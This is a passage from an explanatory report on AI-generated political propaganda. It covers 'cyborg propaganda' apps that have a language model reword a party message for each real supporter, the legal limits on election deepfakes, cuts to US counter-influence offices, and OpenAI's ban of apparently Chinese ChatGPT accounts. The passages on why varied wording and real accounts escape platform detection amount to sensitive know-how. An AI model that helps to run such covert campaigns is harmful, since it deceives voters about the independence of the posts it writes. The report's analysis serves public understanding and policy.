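| Software writes the text | Botnet | Cyborg propaganda |
| People write the text | Troll farm | Grassroots action |

In a campaign of this kind, an organiser chooses a message, sometimes using software that monitors online discussions. A language model then writes a different version for each participant, imitating that person's earlier posts. An app sends the text to the participants, who approve and publish it. The software tracks which versions get the most attention, and the organiser adjusts the next message accordingly.

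In the dam example, the governing party might ask 5,000 members to defend the project. Writing 5,000 short posts with Haiku 5.5, one for each member, would cost about 15 cents, or a few dollars including the model's reasoning. If 200 friends saw each post, the campaign would get a million views, many of them from the same people. The cement company's sixty invented farmers could publish as much text, but these fake accounts have no real friends to read it.

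Platforms find such a campaign hard to police because they mostly look for fake accounts and repeated text. The campaign's accounts belong to real people with years of ordinary activity, and every post is worded differently. Facebook's parent company, Meta, has a rule against groups that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. But Kunst and colleagues cite research which found that Meta has narrowed the rule over time towards "adversarial threat actors", a description that hardly fits a party's own members.

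When a party's app words the same message differently for each supporter to post, readers think that thousands of people have separately reached the same opinion. The supporters are who they claim to be and may agree with every word, so the deception is about their independence. Parties have always handed out slogans and template letters, but identical signs at a rally make the coordination obvious, whereas the app's varied wording conceals it. A line at the end of each post naming the party's app would remove most of the deception.

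There is some evidence that cyborg propaganda is already in use, but it is limited. The clearest case is LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes unique comments for people to post on their own accounts. Investigative reporters confirmed that it had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Another company, Greenfly, advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates", but Kunst and colleagues treat such marketing as evidence of what firms offer rather than what they have done. They also cite the Chinese firm GoLaxy, which is a weaker example because its leaked files describe AI personas, and cyborg propaganda requires real people.

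Nobody has measured whether cyborg propaganda persuades anyone, and Kunst and colleagues say their case for regulating it doesn't depend on whether it does. Some effect is plausible because readers know the person posting, and messages between acquaintances can be unusually effective. But friends may also notice if someone who normally posts about football suddenly posts about tax policy. The method also needs willing participants, and fringe movements have few. Some campaigns try to get round this by asking users to report the political leanings of their friends and neighbours, which the software can match with voter records.

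### The defence of domestic AI propaganda

Parties have to persuade people to win elections, and most AI-assisted campaigning is no more sinister than a printed leaflet. Its defenders also say that cheap tools help campaigns with little money. Axios reports that Republicans find AI advertisements cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose a local candidate has $5,000, and a conventional video costs $3,000 to make while an AI-generated one costs $20. With the AI-generated video, the candidate can spend $4,980 on showing it instead of $2,000, which at five cents a view buys 99,600 views instead of 40,000. A Senate campaign with $10 million would save the same $2,980, about 0.03% of its budget.

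In the midterms, however, most of the identified spending came from the party that was outspending its opponents in Senate races. This suggests that rich campaigns had no reason to leave the tools to poor ones. A cheap video also lets a well-funded sponsor attack more often, as Citizens for Sanity did with six advertisements in a few days. The spending figures don't refute the defence, though, because the Wesleyan count was based on paid advertising and would miss a poor candidate who posted a home-made cartoon for free.

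There is a similar defence of cyborg propaganda. Residents fighting a corporation might be ignored individually but noticed if they post together. People who struggle to write could express opinions they already hold, and dissidents might be safer if thousands published at the same moment. Kunst and colleagues accept these benefits on four conditions: poor groups can get the tools on similar terms to rich ones, participants can see who is behind a message and who funds it, participants can substantially change the text, and the operator is identifiable and follows the same disclosure rules as other political spenders.

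They conclude that commercial systems fail all four conditions. That is a strong conclusion to base largely on advertising material, leaked documents and a few investigations, especially since they also note that users can edit a text before posting it. The conditions are still a practical test. For example, a residents' association would pass if it wrote its own messages and told its members who paid for the app, even if everyone used AI to improve their grammar.

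### Open sponsors and perceived legitimacy

A party that uses AI openly can have standing, which is one part of perceived legitimacy, without having credibility, which is the other. Few people deny that a party is entitled to address voters, so the NRSC and Fidesz had standing from the start. But viewers know that a party wants to win, so they may discount what it says about an opponent. Some might find a foreigner posing as a neighbour more believable than an honest advertisement from a party they oppose.

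A domestic sponsor can also lose standing through its use of AI. In a poll of likely voters that Greenwood cites, 95 per cent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 per cent objected even to an AI voice that sounded like the campaign's own candidate. People don't always punish what they condemn in a survey, but near-unanimous disapproval suggests that voters don't excuse impersonation by a compatriot.

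The advertisements are therefore better evidence that domestic speakers have large audiences than that people believe them more. Parties reached voters through paid airtime and accounts that people already followed. No evidence so far suggests that voters found the fabricated scenes more convincing because Americans or Hungarians had made them.

Cyborg propaganda may benefit more from legitimacy, because the apparent source is a friend or neighbour with no obvious stake in the result. A foreign government could gain the same advantage by secretly paying for a coordination app. The people posting would be real citizens who might sincerely agree with the messages, and neither they nor their friends would know who had written them.

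## Why domestic operations are harder to counter

If a foreign government secretly paid for a party's coordination app, US prosecutors could charge the people who took the money with failing to register as foreign agents. If an American millionaire paid for the same app and posts, prosecutors could pursue little beyond a possible breach of campaign finance rules. US law therefore strongly supports the premise that domestic misinformation is harder to remove or answer. The difference is smaller in practice because the United States has cut much of its defence against foreign operations.

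### Tools for use against foreigners

Most of the tools that governments have for countering influence operations depend on a foreign connection:

| Tool | Effect on a foreign operation | Use against a country's own citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Freeze the operators' money and stop others doing business with them | Rare in a democracy |
| Indictment | Names the suspects, who usually stay abroad | Possible only if the campaign broke a criminal law |
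| Registration of foreign agents | Makes people who work for a foreign sponsor disclose it | Applies only if their sponsor is foreign |
| Broadcast ban | Takes a foreign state's channel off the air | Hard to distinguish from censorship |
| Intelligence work | Identifies operators through spying and warns the public | Tightly restricted, because it means spying on citizens |

Criminal charges against foreign operatives can disrupt an influence operation even if nobody goes to prison. When prosecutors announced the Tenet Media case in September 2024, they had not arrested the two RT employees they had charged, but YouTube removed the company's channel within days. The company's American commentators kept their own channels and could legally go on expressing the same opinions.

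The European Union banned broadcasts by RT and Sputnik in March 2022, whereas American distributors dropped RT voluntarily. US law protects even foreign propaganda to some extent, because citizens have a right to receive it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

European policy also concentrates on "foreign information manipulation and interference". Gaufman and Schoonvelde describe how the EU's diplomatic service has expanded this work since 2015. The service has a standard method for analysing operators' tactics and a system through which member states alert one another. It is not diplomats' role to investigate a German party's messages to Germans, so this work leaves out domestic operations. The EU's Digital Services Act is broader, because it requires the largest platforms to assess and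 reduce risks to elections, whoever causes them.

### False political speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The government can still punish lies that do particular kinds of harm, such as fraud, perjury and defamation. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. Without this protection, officials could decide which of their opponents' claims were true.

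Several states have tried to regulate election deepfakes anyway. In 2024, Hawaii passed one of the broadest laws. According to the US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), it applied from February of each election year until the general election. The law made it a crime to distribute an AI-generated or digitally altered advertisement that would make a reasonable viewer believe someone had said or done something they hadn't, if the distributor recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing people's votes.

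A label would have made the advertisement legal, but on a video the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The small "AI-generated" notice on the Republican video of James Talarico would probably not have met that standard.

The satirical website The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, Dawn O'Brien, challenged the law before it had stopped them from posting anything. O'Brien wanted to publish AI-generated pictures of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". Green had signed the law, so the state could have prosecuted one of his critics for mocking it.

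Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down on 30 January 2026, finding that it discriminated by content and by speaker (quoted in Washington Times, 2026). It exempted broadcasters, for example, unless they had helped to make the deceptive material. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, also considers the law too broad. For instance, it refers to the risk of changing votes, which is the purpose of every campaign advertisement. Hawaii agreed to settle the case in May, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, the legal group that represented the challengers.

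California lost twice in court in August 2025. One of the losses was over a law that let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue for damages and required satirists to label their work. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez accepted the state's interest in protecting elections but found that the law censored speech and compelled it. California appealed, and the case was still before a federal appeals court in March 2026.

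The other law required platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* explains that Mendez rejected it because of Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A state could therefore lose such a case even if the Constitution did not protect the deepfake.

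Minnesota's law has lasted longer. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* describes it as a ban on sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person knows it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. These conditions are narrower than Hawaii's. However, Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court left the ban in force in February because a challenger had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, which does not establish that the law is constitutional.

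Victims of domestic lies can use defamation law in ways that victims of foreign lies rarely can. Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss could sue Rudy Giuliani because they knew who he was and an American court had jurisdiction over him. Talarico would find it much harder to sue the people behind Storm-1516. But the jury's $148 million award came three years after the 2020 election, and a false claim about voting software or postal ballots in general may not defame anyone.

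### What companies forbid and what they can see

The First Amendment restricts governments, so private companies can remove speech that a legislature can't ban. They generally act against covert operations whether the operators are foreign or domestic. Anthropic stopped the apparently domestic operations in Kenya and Bangladesh, and TikTok removed accounts run from Romania in support of a Romanian candidate.

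Social media companies are much more tolerant of politicians who lie under their own names than of networks of fake accounts. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme, which had already exempted politicians' own posts. Federal law also forbids television stations to censor a candidate's advertisements. A party can therefore often openly publish a false claim that a platform would delete if it came from fake accounts.

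AI companies can intervene earlier because their models can refuse to write the text. But a model can't reliably determine whether a new accusation against a candidate is false, and the company often doesn't know where the text will appear.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows what a company can find out about an influence operation. In June 2026 OpenAI announced it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users wrote instructions in Simplified Chinese, asked for posts in English, and used VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. They also uploaded their own work reports, one of which described how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts in case the platform deleted some.

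OpenAI could match text and images from ChatGPT with posts on X. It judged that one group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It could not identify the institution behind a second group, which attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Other accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their personal data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI linked them to the second group only through public behaviour, such as reposting the same material.

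A domestic operation would leave fewer clues than a foreign one. A campaign worker in Ohio would write in English from a country where OpenAI permits access, and might ask for 200 posts in different voices. OpenAI would see the request but couldn't tell whether the posts were for 200 real volunteers or 200 invented people unless the worker mentioned it. If the worker used a downloaded model, OpenAI would see nothing. Closer monitoring might catch more covert campaigns, but it would mean examining the political drafts of many citizens who had done nothing wrong.

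### US defences after the 2025 cuts

The federal government has long been better able than outside researchers to detect foreign operations, because it can spy on the operators as well as read their posts. Since late 2024 it has lost or reduced most of the offices that used this advantage. The table draws mainly on the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026).

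| Office | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Coordinated responses to foreign propaganda | Congress failed to extend its funding in December 2024, and the department closed it |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated operations and shared information with states and social media companies | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
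| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helped states to secure elections and warned them about foreign threats | It lost about a third of its staff, reportedly including more than a dozen who monitored foreign disinformation |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Tracked foreign campaigns and warned the public | The director announced in August 2025 that other offices would absorb its work |

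Officials defended the cuts as a way to end political abuse. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, accused the influence centre of politicising intelligence. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* disputes this, noting that the centre had also documented Iranian efforts against Trump and had not recommended censoring anyone. Before the 2024 election, the centre alerted the public to a fake Russian video of postal ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania, which helped others debunk it quickly.

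Prosecutors have also had less freedom to act since February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the foreign-agent law to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage". King & Spalding's *Trump’s DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) notes that a literal reading could exclude operations that spread information instead of stealing it. Prosecutors might therefore not bring the Tenet Media case today. The Justice Department kept civil enforcement, however, and KRDO reported that officials said investigators would still pursue illegal foreign attempts to influence elections.

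In 2026, CISA published its election security plan only 40 days before the midterms, and the plan did not mention any specific threat from Russia, China or Iran. ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026) quotes Maine's Democratic secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, who called communication with the agency "sporadic and irregular". She wanted the government to restore intelligence briefings about foreign adversaries. Her Republican counterpart in West Virginia, Kris Warner, said some help had continued throughout, though his office had hired a departing CISA adviser.

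In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. Intelligence agencies were still following Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts but had fewer ways to share what they learned. According to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), these channels were at their weakest since 2016.

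Private investigators filled part of the gap, as Lead Stories and Graphika did with the video that falsely accused Talarico. But they could start only after the operators had posted something. An intelligence agency might learn of a plan before then, and it can sometimes identify who ordered it.

Nobody has measured whether the cuts allowed more foreign operations to succeed. The loss of briefings and staff is good evidence that defences are weaker, but not that foreign operations have done more damage. In January, CNN (2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner as saying that procedures from Trump's first term had so far helped to prevent a disaster.

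In the United States, a foreign operation whose sponsor is unknown has become nearly as hard to counter as a covert domestic one. Both can use false names and downloaded models, and investigators do not know which laws apply until they identify the sponsor. If the operation proves to be foreign, the government still has far more options than it does against a domestic one. A lie that a famous politician tells openly is harder to remove than either, because everyone already knows its source.

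### The cost of calling an argument foreign

The first group that OpenAI banned had joined American opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI. Its users posed as ordinary Americans and argued that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to turn a real regional newspaper's reporting on a power grid operator's auction prices into comic strips, which they posted on X with links to real news stories.

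The posts seem to have drawn little genuine response. OpenAI found no evidence that they had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts and did not suggest that they had shifted public opinion. The company called the debate legitimate and acknowledged that people were already worried about energy prices. It described the claims about stolen ChatGPT data as "entirely false", but did not say this about the claims that data centres increased electricity costs.

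OpenAI has a direct interest in this dispute because it needs data centres, which is a reason to be careful about the importance it attaches to the accounts. There is less reason to doubt that they were Chinese, since the company had their instructions and work reports. The report presents posts that drew little response as a threat to "a foundation of US technological leadership", and a supporter of data centres could easily quote it against residents who have never seen a Chinese post. In Chow and Levin's experiment, protesters lost support when people read that foreigners had helped them. It is not known whether merely agreeing with a foreign campaign does similar harm.

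When foreign accounts are a small minority, even an accurate detection tool can flag more citizens than foreigners. Suppose 10,000 accounts argue against the dam and foreigners run 50 of them. A tool that catches 90 per cent of the foreign accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones would flag 45 foreign accounts and about 100 genuine ones. More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to citizens with a right to object.

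Foreign operators often join political arguments that citizens started. CNN reported that Chinese state-media accounts repeated Trump's attacks on Zohran Mamdani before Mamdani won New York's 2025 mayoral election, while some pro-Iranian influencers attacked him for being too friendly to Zionism. If platforms had deleted all these posts, Trump's own attacks would have stayed online.

Politicians can also use claims of foreign interference to cast doubt on an election. In July 2026 Trump claimed that China had interfered in a past US election. PBS noted that intelligence officials had told him in January 2021 that China had not interfered in the 2020 vote. By October leading Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees were preparing for him to make a similar claim if his party lost the midterms, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they're wary Trump won't accept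 results of election* (2026).

South Korea is a more serious example. International IDEA's *Resisting Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*, a 2025 study by an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, found that domestic actors there had exploited stories of foreign interference, far-right rhetoric and disinformation about gender. Their audience was deeply divided and distrusted mainstream media. The study describes the campaign as culminating in an attempted coup, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. Yoon partly justified sending troops to the election commission by saying its systems were vulnerable to North Korean hackers.

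International IDEA also studied Georgia, South Africa and the United States, and concluded that foreign operations could not succeed without domestic help. In South Africa, politicians made baseless claims of election fraud, while any foreign effect on the 2024 election seemed limited. In Georgia, Russian outlets have little appeal for Georgian speakers, who instead hear similar messages from local parties and media, often without recognising the connection to Russia. But International IDEA also argues that foreign states may help create a country's weaknesses as well as exploit them, especially where democratic institutions are already failing.

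### Rules based on conduct

A government or platform could avoid some of these problems by basing its rules on what operators do instead of where they come from. It could ban people from hiding who pays for a campaign, running accounts in the names of invented people or impersonating real ones. The table compares such a rule with a ban on foreign operations.

| Case | Does a ban on foreign operations cover it? | Does a ban on hidden sponsors and false identities cover it? |
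|---|---|---|
| Russian accounts with American names in 2016 | Yes | Yes |
| The French advertising firm's fake local newsrooms | Unclear until someone identifies the clients | Yes |
| Kenyan posts in the voices of ordinary citizens | Probably not | Yes |
| Chinese accounts posing as opponents of data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Real Americans who oppose data centres | No, but they may come under suspicion | No |
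| The Republican video of an AI-generated Talarico | No | Not if the rule allows labelled imitations |
| Trump's stolen-election claim | No | No |

The main advantage of a conduct-based rule is that it can work before anyone knows the sponsor's nationality. TikTok, for example, could remove the fake accounts in Romania without knowing who had paid for their comments. The rule would also cover private firms that sell influence to clients in several countries, and it would not exempt domestic sponsors.

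But a rule against deception about identity would not have stopped the false claim about the 2020 election, because Trump made it under his own name. Stopping it would have required a rule against false political content, which American courts would probably reject and a government could easily abuse. The strongest support for the fourth premise is that the domestic speakers with the largest audiences have the least need for the deceptive methods that companies and governments can most safely forbid.

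Critics object that even a conduct-based rule would help governments police their opponents. A ruling party could call a protest movement a coordinated network, or demand the names of dissidents who write under pseudonyms. International IDEA found that people in Georgia had turned the tools for fighting disinformation against civil society groups and political rivals. In 2024, the ruling party there passed a foreign-agent law, modelled on Russian policy, for organisations that get more than a fifth of their funding from abroad.

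Georgia's foreign-agent law is a warning about any such power, but it counts at least as much against rules based on nationality. It affects Georgian organisations because of where their money comes from, whether or not they have deceived anyone. A government that wants to silence critics can use either kind of rule, so the safeguards matter more than the choice between them. For example, a rule could apply only to paid or automated campaigns above a certain size and require an independent court to approve any order to reveal a name.

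American law already distinguishes between sponsors and individual speakers. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for political spending in *Citizens United* in 2010, but in 1995 it protected Margaret McIntyre's right to hand out anonymous leaflets against a school tax in Ohio. A law could therefore probably require the cement company to disclose that it was paying for sixty invented farmers, while letting a real farmer oppose the dam anonymously.
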